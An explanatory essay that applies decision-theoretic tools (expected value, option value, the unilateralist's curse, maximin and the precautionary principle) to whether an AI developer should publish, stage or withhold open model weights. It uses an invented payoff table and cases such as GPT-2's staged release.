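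A related argument, the Dutch book, concerns people whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose someone gives Harmless and Dangerous a 60% chance each, and pays 60 cents per state for a bet that returns $1 if that state occurs. Exactly one bet will pay, so the person spends $1.20, gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever happens. The argument depends on the assumption that a rational person will always take one side of a bet, which Phillips-Robins accepts many people find far-fetched. He replies that people who refuse to bet still have to make decisions.

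However, publishing the weights in the running example implies that p is below 3.4% only if the developer is maximising expected value. A developer that chose Stage because of minimax regret would not have considered p, so its choice would reveal nothing about what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out more generally that even when someone's choices fit the expected-value formula, other combinations of beliefs and rules can fit them equally well. Friedman's argument also does not make a guess more accurate.

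But one can still work out the values of p for which a given choice has the best expected value, and ask the person making it to defend them. A developer that publishes the weights on the ground that the benefits outweigh the risks should be able to explain why p is below 3.4%. That is easier than naming p exactly. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the uncertain inputs and reports where the verdict changes. It helps most when the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold. Here it doesn't, and the analyst has to say so. (Some theorists go further and replace the single p with a range in the rule itself.)

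The research organisation Rethink Priorities defends rough numbers on similar grounds. It doesn't take its models literally, but it has found that replacing numbers with qualitative judgements usually makes the difficulties worse. Two people who both call a risk "low" may be thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and they are more likely to notice if they write the numbers down.

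Phillips-Robins turned the argument into a proposal for US law. US government agencies have to assess the costs and benefits of new regulations under Circular A-4, a White House guidance document. He proposed an amendment instructing them to quantify these costs and benefits for catastrophic risks too, and to give a separate qualitative justification whenever the result depends on very uncertain estimates of small probabilities. The main alternative was the precautionary principle, which calls for strong action against extreme threats even when nobody knows their probability. Phillips-Robins rejected it because he thought it lacks a sound theoretical basis and often gives no definite answer, and because benefit-cost analysis is too entrenched in US regulation to replace. He was also concerned that policymakers often ignore catastrophic risks. Some climate models that the government used to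 set its social cost of carbon left out extreme warming, and no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of preventing bioterrorism. The Supreme Court has also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

He also wanted agencies to publish yearly reports with expert estimates of such risks and their uncertainty, so that Congress and the public could challenge the reasoning. The proposal applies to regulators, and a company deciding whether to publish a model has no such duty. It would matter if a government considered restricting open weights, because the agency in charge would have to estimate the lost benefits as well as the prevented harm.

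### Small chances of enormous harm

Expected value can also give the most weight to the outcomes people know least about. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presents the best-known version of this argument, which concerns "fat-tailed" distributions, in which the probability of extreme events falls slowly as they get larger. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Pandemics have a fat tail, and the few worst ones account for most of the deaths.

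Suppose that a release has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 900, a 0.1% chance of a loss of 9,000 and a 0.01% chance of a loss of 90,000. Each possibility lowers the expected value by 9. If the pattern continues, each further possibility lowers it by another 9, so the total depends entirely on how many the analyst includes. If the probability instead falls only fivefold each time the loss grows tenfold, each possibility counts twice as much as the one before, and the least likely disasters dominate the sum.

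Weitzman argued that this pattern is hard to avoid when the structure of a problem is uncertain. Observations provide little evidence about events far outside past experience, so an analyst who admits that ignorance has to assign a substantial probability to extreme outcomes. For climate change, he put the probability of eventual warming above 10°C at roughly 5% and above 20°C at roughly 1%, and called these estimates extremely crude. Economic models usually assume that each dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. The value of another dollar then rises without limit as a disaster brings consumption close to zero, and under Weitzman's assumptions it rises faster than the probability of the disaster falls. The expected value of saving a little for such a future becomes infinite, so the ordinary calculation no longer gives a usable answer.

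The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result requires strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports his calculation that the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. The world actually spent perhaps $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids. This is good evidence that people don't have the preferences in Weitzman's model, though they may also be spending too little on asteroids.

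Setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be would make the sum finite. If the payoff is the number of people killed, the limit is everyone alive. But Phillips-Robins warns that any such limit is partly arbitrary and that the answer can depend heavily on where it is set. He cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. Greenblatt's $1 million to $10 million per life implies at least $8,000 trillion for 8 billion people. If extinction costs $600 trillion and misuse costs Greenblatt's $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, release would have to reduce extinction risk by 0.017 to 0.17 percentage points to be justified, up from 0.00125 points. Greenblatt might still think open weights achieve this, but it is a much stronger claim.

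The limit also matters in the running example. The figure of −900 averages outcomes from a minor outbreak to a global pandemic. If the true average is ten times worse, the threshold between Release and Stage falls from 3.4% to 0.35%. If it is a hundred times worse, the threshold is 0.035%, and Release is not the best choice for any p in the range.

Even when payoffs are finite, a large enough one can dominate an expected value calculation, however small its probability. Philosophers call this fanaticism. For example, some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and a naive calculation might have justified banning them on that basis. Treating very small probabilities as zero would avoid this, but Rethink Priorities points out that it gives up continuity and creates an arbitrary cutoff. An analyst who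 ignores a chance of one in 100 billion might let a very slightly larger chance determine the whole decision.

Phillips-Robins also argues that fanaticism is hard to reject. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is better than saving one person for certain. If we repeatedly lower the probability slightly and greatly increase the number of people saved, each change looks like an improvement, but after enough steps the chance of saving anyone is tiny. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step made things worse, and no step is an obvious choice.

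Opponents of open weights can point to a small chance that a published model helps someone cause human extinction, and supporters can point to a small chance that research on published models prevents it. The calculation favors whichever side assigns the larger number to its scenario. This is a good reason to ask, as Phillips-Robins does, for a plausible account of how the effect would happen.

### The optimizer's curse

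Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest expected value will usually turn out to be worth less than estimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are each worth 50 points, and each estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20. The highest of the three estimates will be about 67 on average, because the option that ranks first is likely to be one whose estimate happens to be too high.

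The problem is worse for options with more uncertain estimates, which in the running example means Release. If the developer underestimates p by one percentage point, it overstates the value of Release by 10 points but the value of Stage by only just over 1.

The usual correction is to move each estimate towards a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before looking at the details of the case:

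adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

Here w is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error, so noisier estimates get less weight. Phillips-Robins recommends this kind of adjustment as a defence against fanaticism. He notes that in some models the adjusted value falls as the claimed benefit grows, because a claim to save billions of lives is evidence of an error in the analysis.

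Suppose p is 1% and the developer's prior for the value of this kind of option has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50. The estimate for Release is 90, with a typical error of 100, so w is 0.2 and the adjusted value is 18. The estimate for Stage is 69, with a typical error of 20, so w is 0.86 and the adjusted value is about 59. The correction makes Stage the better choice, although p hasn't changed.

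But the prior is also a judgement. Someone who believes that past open models have done a lot of good might start from an average of 80 instead of 0. Release would then be ahead again, at 82 against 70. An opponent could reply that past models were too weak to be good evidence about this one, and there is no formula for deciding which earlier releases are similar enough to count.

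## Irreversibility, waiting and other developers

The expected value of the reversible choice, withholding the weights, already includes the value of what the developer will learn before it has to commit. A decision rule based on expected value therefore doesn't need extra caution just because the developer can't undo publication.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry in the same year. Their work became the standard treatment of irreversible choices in environmental economics. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice about a tract of land over two periods. Development in the first period commits the owner to development in the second. Preservation leaves both choices open, and by the start of the second period the owner knows what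 each is worth. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods and E means "the expected value of", the owner compares:

- Develop now: B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop)]
- Preserve now: B₁(preserve) + E[max{B₂(preserve), B₂(develop)}]

The maximum is inside the expectation because the owner picks the better use after learning the facts. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, instead replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages and picked the better average at the start. The option value is the difference between the two methods:

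option value = E[max{B₂(preserve), B₂(develop)}] − max{E[B₂(preserve)], E[B₂(develop)]}

The value of being able to wait for information before deciding is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. Many economists call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that, unlike this one, depends on risk aversion. Fisher shows that it is equivalent to a result about business investment, in which the right to postpone building a factory is like a financial option to buy a share.

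In the running example, publication corresponds to development, and a year of hosted access corresponds to preservation. Suppose p is 1%. A developer that waited a year and learned nothing would still publish, with an expected value of 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 900 = 60.3. With testing, Stage is worth 68.85, so the option value is 8.55 points. Release is still the best choice, at 90, because the delay loses more than the option value adds.

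If p is 10%, a developer with no test results would keep the weights private after the year and get 0. With testing it gets 58.5, all of which is option value. The option value is highest, at about 62 points, when p is about 7.2%, because a developer without test results would then do equally well on average by publishing late or never publishing.

The Stage row of the table already includes this gain, because testing changes −900 to −45. Giving Stage a further bonus for being reversible counts the same advantage twice.

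### When waiting beats releasing now

Let c be the cost of delay in the Harmless state (30 points), H the harm in the Dangerous state (900), and d the chance that testing detects a real danger (0.95). Waiting costs c with probability 1 − p and averts dH with probability p. It beats immediate release when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × c, or p/(1 − p) > c/(dH)

The right-hand side is 30/855, or about 0.035, which gives the threshold of 3.4% for p found earlier.

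If d is zero, no value of p below 100% satisfies the condition. The developer would lose a year of benefits and then publish the model even if it was dangerous. As Fisher notes, postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision-maker learns something while waiting. A developer that has no useful tests should choose between publishing now and never publishing, and in the example those options are equally good when p is 10%.

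Testing averts harm only if the developer acts on what it finds, so d is the chance that testing finds the danger and the developer then withholds the weights. Tests can also raise false alarms, which the example ignores. If they wrongly stopped 10% of harmless models, the average loss from staging in the Harmless state would rise from 30 to 37 points, and the threshold would rise to about 4.1%.

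At p = 1%, Release is best when the alternative is a year's delay, because waiting that long loses more than it saves. But if a shorter test had the same 95% detection rate, and the loss from delay were proportional to time, any wait of up to about 105 days would be better than immediate release.

### Lasting losses from waiting

The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. It adds that a policy's costs may be irreversible, as may the loss of the benefits it protects. Owners who have invested in a fishing fleet, for example, can't easily convert it to another use. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that regulators should be willing to pay for flexibility when they face irreversible harm, but he recognises that precautions can also cause irreversible losses.

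Some losses from waiting to release model weights are temporary. A researcher who can't study a model this year may be able to next year. Other losses may last. Customers who build their products around one company's hosted service may never move, and an attacker may break into a hospital network that an open model would have helped to secure. Commey also allows for lasting losses under controlled access, including political capture and the compromise of the provider.

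If a year's wait causes a permanent loss of 20 points in either state, on top of the 30 points of delayed benefits, the threshold rises from 3.4% to about 5.6%. For waiting to be wrong even at p = 10%, the permanent loss would have to exceed 58.5 points, nearly twice the original cost of the delay. Someone who argues that withholding is also irreversible therefore has to argue that the loss is large. Likewise, an irreversible but trivial harm from publication wouldn't justify a year's wait.

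The argument for waiting also assumes that the developer can keep the weights private. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. After a leak, the developer can no longer decide whether or when to release the weights, even though it chose the reversible option.

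### When a rival may publish first

A rival can have the same effect as a leak. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another developer publishes an equally capable model early in the year. If it does, attackers can use the rival's weights, and waiting averts no harm. The expected harm averted falls to a fifth of its previous value, and the condition becomes

p/(1 − p) > 30/(0.2 × 855) = 0.175

The threshold is now 14.9%. Every value of p in the range of 0.1% to 10% is below it, so on this calculation the developer should publish now rather than stage the release.

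But the calculation leaves out the benefits of the rival's model. Hospitals, researchers and small firms can download it too, so they lose less when the first developer delays. If the loss from delay also falls by four-fifths, from 30 to 6 points, the right-hand side returns to 0.035 and the threshold to 3.4%. The possibility of a rival then leaves the threshold unchanged but narrows the gap between waiting and releasing. At p = 10%, waiting beats release by 58.5 points if there is no rival, and by 11.7 if there is an 80% chance of one.

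The argument that "somebody else will release it anyway" therefore favours publication only if the rival's model is a better substitute for attackers than for legitimate users. That may be true if attackers are quicker to find and adapt what they need, and Commey models this possibility. But the rival's model may instead be a better substitute for legitimate users. If the rival had removed hazardous biology from its training data, for example, its model might serve ordinary users well but be no help to someone making a virus. The benefit lost by delaying would then shrink while the harm averted stayed the same, and the threshold would fall to 0.7%.

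The 80% is invented, but strong rivals are easy to find. The Wire China reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a website-coding leaderboard within a day of its launch in July 2026. This is good evidence that rivals can catch up in coding, but weak evidence about virology.

A rival's decision may also depend on what the developer does. In August 2019, midway through the staged release of its language model GPT-2, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model. It also said that it knew of no public release of a model the size of the largest GPT-2, and that two other teams had explicitly adopted similar staged approaches. If waiting lowered the chance of a rival release from 80% to 40%, and the loss from delay stayed at 30 points, the threshold would fall from 14.9% to 5.5%.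 A developer that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed may miss this effect. And if every developer publishes because it expects the others to, they may all publish models they would have preferred to test first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers with good intentions may publish too often because there are several of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but estimates its value with some error. Since one member is enough, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group.

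Let the true value of the action be V, and let each of N members see V plus an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the chance that at least one member wrongly judges a harmful action to be good is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. A single member makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%, and this chance approaches 100% as the group grows, even if no member is biased or selfish. If the action is good, having many potential actors helps, because somebody will probably go ahead even if others are too cautious.

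In the running example, suppose the true value of p is 10%, so the developer should stage the release. Several developers have similar models, and each will publish if its own estimate of p is below 3.4%. Their estimates are right on average (on a logarithmic scale) but typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. With four developers, the chance of at least one mistaken release is about 51%, and with ten it is about 83%.

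Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do so.

The members could share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This might correct the outlying estimates, but the members may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing can also spread hazardous information, as it might if developers compared what their models know about viruses.

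Each member could instead adjust its own estimate by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it to be harmful. In a version of the model where true values average zero and vary as much as the errors do, a member of a pair should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. In the running example, if each of four developers published only when its estimate of p was below about 1.5%, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 16%, the same as for a single developer. This method needs no communication, but it requires a good guess at the number of developers and the size of their errors. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

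The members could also keep their own beliefs but defer to the group when they act. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. This approach is harder to apply to model weights, because national laws don't settle a disagreement between countries, and the country with the most favourable view of release may in effect decide for everyone. It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among developers leaves out the people who would bear the harm, as well as any company that decided not to build such a model because it thought the risk too high.

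One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that their principle could do harm where people are already strongly biased against acting alone. The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If four regulators could each veto a release with a true value of +1, and made the same kind of errors, at least one would wrongly block it about half the time.

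The model probably exaggerates the curse among AI developers because it treats their errors as independent. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, and four developers who all make the same mistake are no more likely to publish than one. But the model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, which probably understates the curse, because a company that profits from publication has an additional reason to go ahead.

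Other developers therefore affect the decision in two opposite ways. If a rival is likely to release a model, p may have to be higher before waiting is worthwhile. But a developer that may be the most optimistic of many has reason to distrust its own low estimate of p, most of all when others have a similar model and have chosen not to publish it.

### Nine months for GPT-2, eleven days for Kimi K3

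OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but initially published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The next two followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November (Synced, 2019). Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest model's weights. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI lists the dangers it had in mind, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped the staged release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

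GPT-2's staged release differed from the Stage option in the running example because OpenAI published weights at every step and couldn't take any of them back. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some of the standard results need modification when development can be partial instead of all or nothing. Unlike private testing, partial release lets the developer see what strangers do with a real model, but those strangers may do some harm.

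The nine months gave OpenAI evidence about how the model sizes differed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest model because it was only slightly more convincing than one the public already had. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, though it had estimated in August that a practical system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

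OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Someone could have used the model for propaganda without being noticed, and nobody outside the project could misuse the largest version while it was private. Spam and propaganda are common enough that nine months of public use could still provide some evidence about their risk, but nine months without a rare event such as a deliberate epidemic would provide almost no evidence about the risk of one.

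Other developers had also reduced the value of the delay before it ended. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and larger language models were public by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had helped develop another model released in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

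The wait for Kimi K3 was much shorter. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days of public use could reveal obvious faults, common ways around the model's refusals and some patterns of misuse on Moonshot's own service. That was too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study of novices, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. At launch, Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reported that a later technical report would give details of the model's evaluation. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the technical report came out alongside the weights. Outsiders therefore could not check those details before Moonshot published the weights.

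Such a short wait can still be worthwhile because the developer loses so little by it. If a year's delay loses 30 points, eleven days lose about 0.9. At p = 1%, the wait is worthwhile if it has a 10% chance of catching a real danger, and at p = 3.4% a chance of about 3% is enough. But waiting helps only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. OpenAI said in August 2019 that findings from its partners, or misuse of the model it had just published, could change its plan for the largest GPT-2. Moonshot announced at launch that the full weights would follow soon, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes them as arriving "as promised". If Moonshot would have kept that promise whatever it found, d was zero and the eleven days had no option value.

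## Maximin and the precautionary principle

A developer that can't settle on a value for p can use maximin, which compares the options only by their worst payoffs. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the rule between 1939 and 1950.

In the running example, the worst payoffs are −900 for Release, −45 for Stage and 0 for Withhold, so maximin picks Withhold. The choice is the same whether p is 50% or one in a billion, because the Dangerous state stays in the table as long as p is above zero. The benefits don't affect the choice either, so maximin would still pick Withhold if Release were worth a million points in the Harmless state.

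Wald treats the choice as a game in which the developer moves first and an opponent who knows the move then picks the state. Terrorists resemble this opponent in one respect, because they can look through the published models and use the most helpful one. But no opponent decides how much virology knowledge a model contains or how hard it is to grow a virus, so the game is too pessimistic about much of the difference between the Harmless and Dangerous states.

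Maximin has the practical advantage of requiring only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. A developer can rank an epidemic as worse than a year's delay in research without saying how many years of delay would be equally bad.

### What counts as precaution

Maximin is one way to make the precautionary principle exact, though the principle has no agreed wording. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread Conference wrote a stronger version. They held that people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect,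 and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

Under the Rio version, a developer can't use the lack of proof that releasing model weights is dangerous as a reason to skip precautions, but this doesn't determine whether to choose Stage or Withhold. The Wingspread version would require the developer to show that publication is safe. If David Krueger is right that current tests cannot show this, the developer could not publish a capable model.

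Maximin can also recommend doing nothing about a threat. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying. Some scientists think adding iron acetate would save it, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die anyway. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it. Maximin therefore recommends leaving the lake alone. Hansson considers this the precautionary choice, but someone who thinks precaution means trying to save the lake would disagree.

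### Harsanyi's objection

In the decade after the Second World War, most theorists who wrote about choice under uncertainty favoured maximin or something close to it. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, explains why many gave it up. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and death is worse than a poor job, so the New Yorker must stay, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. Someone who consistently followed maximin could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

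Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Under maximin, a possible disaster determines the choice no matter how unlikely it is. In the running example, if p is one in a million, Release has an expected value of 99.999, but Withhold is still the maximin choice.

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible answers, but he thought it did so only when its choice had an expected utility equal or close to the best option's. Maximin's choice in the running example, Withhold, doesn't meet that condition. For any p between 0.1% and 10%, Withhold has an expected utility of 0, while the best option's is between 58.5 and 99.

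One reply is that streets and bridges are the wrong cases. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* separates everyday risks, where people know most of the variables and the damage is limited, from threats of irreversible ruin such as extinction, and reserves precaution for the second kind. This answers the street example, but it covers a model release only if misuse could cause ruin. An epidemic that killed a million people, for example, would be terrible but would not end humanity.

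Another reply is that Harsanyi's examples, unlike the misuse of a new model, have known probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses this point against economists who say that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Their objection assumes that the chooser has probabilities to be averse to. But Sunstein accepts that it could work in cases of "bounded" uncertainty, where the probability lies somewhere in a known band and every value in the band is small. That describes the running example. Whatever p is between 0.1% and 10%, Stage has a higher expected value than Withhold, so a developer doesn't need to know p to see what maximin would cost it. (Applying maximin to the expected values across the band is a different rule, and it would pick Stage.)

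### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher John Rawls, whose use of maximin Harsanyi was criticising, never proposed it for everyday choices. He thought it suited special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on those circumstances in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Suppose one option brings either $100 or a bullet, another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody can say how likely any of these is. The second option looks clearly better. Gardiner would apply maximin when four conditions hold:

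- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

An open-weight release partly meets the condition about probabilities. Estimates of how likely an attempted attack is are very unreliable, but a range from 0.1% to 10% still rules out many values.

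The condition about gains is harder to meet. Many people can use a withheld model through an API, so the gain at stake is only what open weights add to hosted access. That may be a small convenience for a company that wants a better writing assistant, but it matters much more to a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere, or to Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks outside research on open models could lower the chance of an AI takeover. The Internet Encyclopedia also describes Aldred's reading, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain, however large, can outweigh them. But if open weights might also prevent deaths on the same scale, those deaths would count equally, and this reading would no longer favour withholding.

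Whether the rejected options are unacceptable depends on the model. Publishing a model that helped someone start a pandemic would certainly be unacceptable, while publishing one that only made spam more convincing would not. Stage is hard to classify because its −45 includes a 5% chance of the full loss. Someone who won't accept any chance of the disaster has to reject Stage as well as Release, but if they accept the 5% chance, this condition gives them no reason to prefer Withhold to Stage.

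Anthropic has already banned accounts over biological misuse, so the threat is realistic enough to meet the last condition. But Gardiner's word "realistic" has no precise threshold, and the philosopher David Resnik argues that a threat can be plausible even when people think it almost impossible.

The conditions therefore fit best when a model could plausibly help cause mass deaths and publishing its weights would add little to what users of the hosted version already have. Gardiner thought they also fitted genetically modified crops, an example Sunstein now considers badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that any single set of conditions can capture people's intuitions about precaution. It offers several different safety practices from navigation as a better match for those intuitions.

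### Maximin for regulators

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published in Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that when a new technology poses a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should follow maximin and choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, instead of waiting for better estimates of the risk. He calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that suits this approach, citing a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equivalent. He was responding to an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify restricting people's freedom. Tokson points out that governments already act on risks they can't measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change.

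There is a strong case for acting before the probabilities are precise, but it doesn't require maximin. An expected-value calculation with a 10% chance of extinction would also support regulation. Tokson argues that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its components, such as the development of superhuman AI and its failure to share human goals. The better these estimates are, the less need there is for a rule that ignores probabilities. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its estimated costs outweighed the harms, which is a cost-benefit test.

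His argument is about AI in general and is harder to apply to open weights. If extinction is possible whether or not a developer publishes its model, the worst outcome is the same either way, and maximin ranks the two options equally. It would also rank a policy that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% no higher than one that left it at 10%. Most practical safeguards against misuse, such as filtering virology from the training data or screening DNA orders, would likewise make no difference to the ranking, because they make a disaster less likely but not impossible.

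Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but he lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or bad enough to make up for being unlikely, so conventional cost-benefit analysis may also support eliminating it. Another is a fat-tailed distribution in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The last is Knightian, or deep, uncertainty.

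Even then, Sunstein recommends in his later article asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding it. He imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin requires the ban, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should probably allow the technology. And if a regulator facing many possible catastrophes spends whatever is necessary to eliminate one, it may have nothing left for the others, or for a less extreme danger that is 90% likely.

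These questions lead to a more moderate answer in the running example. Release's worst case is 900 points below Withhold's, while the developer loses at most 100 points by withholding. This is a fairly good reason to avoid immediate release if nobody knows p. But Stage's worst case is only 45 points below Withhold's, and its best case is 70 points above. Sunstein's approach gives little reason to reject Stage, unless the 5% chance of a missed danger is itself unacceptable.

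It is also possible to be cautious without considering only the worst case. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight. For an option with two possible results:

value = worse payoff + r(q) × (better payoff − worse payoff)

Here q is the probability of the better result, and the function r represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives expected value. A cautious person might use r(q) = q², which treats a 90% chance of the better result as if it were 81%. With that function, Stage overtakes Release when p reaches about 1.7%, rather than 3.4%. Withhold is best only when p is above about a third.

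Buchak argues that people who decide for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This seems to apply to releasing a model, since most people whom a pandemic would endanger have no say in the decision. The argument doesn't settle how cautious a reasonable person can be, and the rule also needs a value for p. Buchak defends this approach in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), which argues that concern for worse outcomes is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

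### Adding a state

Maximin ignores how likely each state is, so an analyst can change its verdict by adding a state to the list. For example, the analyst could add two states. In the Undefended state, attackers will get equivalent tools elsewhere, and hospitals and small firms need the open model to protect themselves. In the Hostile power state, a rival country gains a dangerous advantage if the developer withholds the weights, and publishing them a year later is almost too late to prevent this. The payoffs are again invented.

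| Option | Harmless | Dangerous | Undefended | Hostile power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −900 | +50 | 0 |
| Stage | +70 | −45 | −20 | −950 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −60 | −1000 |

With only the first two columns, maximin picks Withhold. Adding Undefended makes the worst payoffs −900 for Release, −45 for Stage and −60 for Withhold, so maximin picks Stage. Adding Hostile power instead makes them −900, −950 and −1000, so maximin picks Release. Supporters and opponents of open weights could each get the answer they want by naming one more danger, without discussing how likely that danger is.

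Expected value is much less sensitive to such additions. If the Hostile power state had a probability of one in 10,000, it would change the gap between Release and Withhold by only about a tenth of a point.

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude some additions, but probably not these. Hugging Face has already needed open-weight models to investigate an attack, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable. When there is a credible catastrophe on both sides, maximin's choice depends on which is worse. If the losses in the Hostile power state were −800 for Stage and −850 for Withhold, maximin would pick Stage instead of Release. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but that is not much of an advantage if the developer has to decide whether a pandemic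 is worse than a shift in world power.

### Changing the baseline

The example measures payoffs relative to today's world. An analyst who wanted to show marginal risk might instead measure them relative to Withhold, by subtracting Withhold's payoff in each state from every payoff in that state. Release would become +110 and Stage +40 in the Undefended state, and +1000 and +50 in the Hostile power state. Withhold would score 0 in every state, while Release and Stage would still lose 900 and 45 in the Dangerous state, so maximin would pick Withhold however many dangers of withholding the analyst had added.

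Any option can gain this advantage. The next table shows each option's worst payoff across the original two states when the analyst measures from a different starting point.

| Baseline | Release | Stage | Withhold | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | −900 | −45 | 0 | Withhold |
| Stage | −855 | 0 | −70 | Stage |
| Release | 0 | −30 | −100 | Release |

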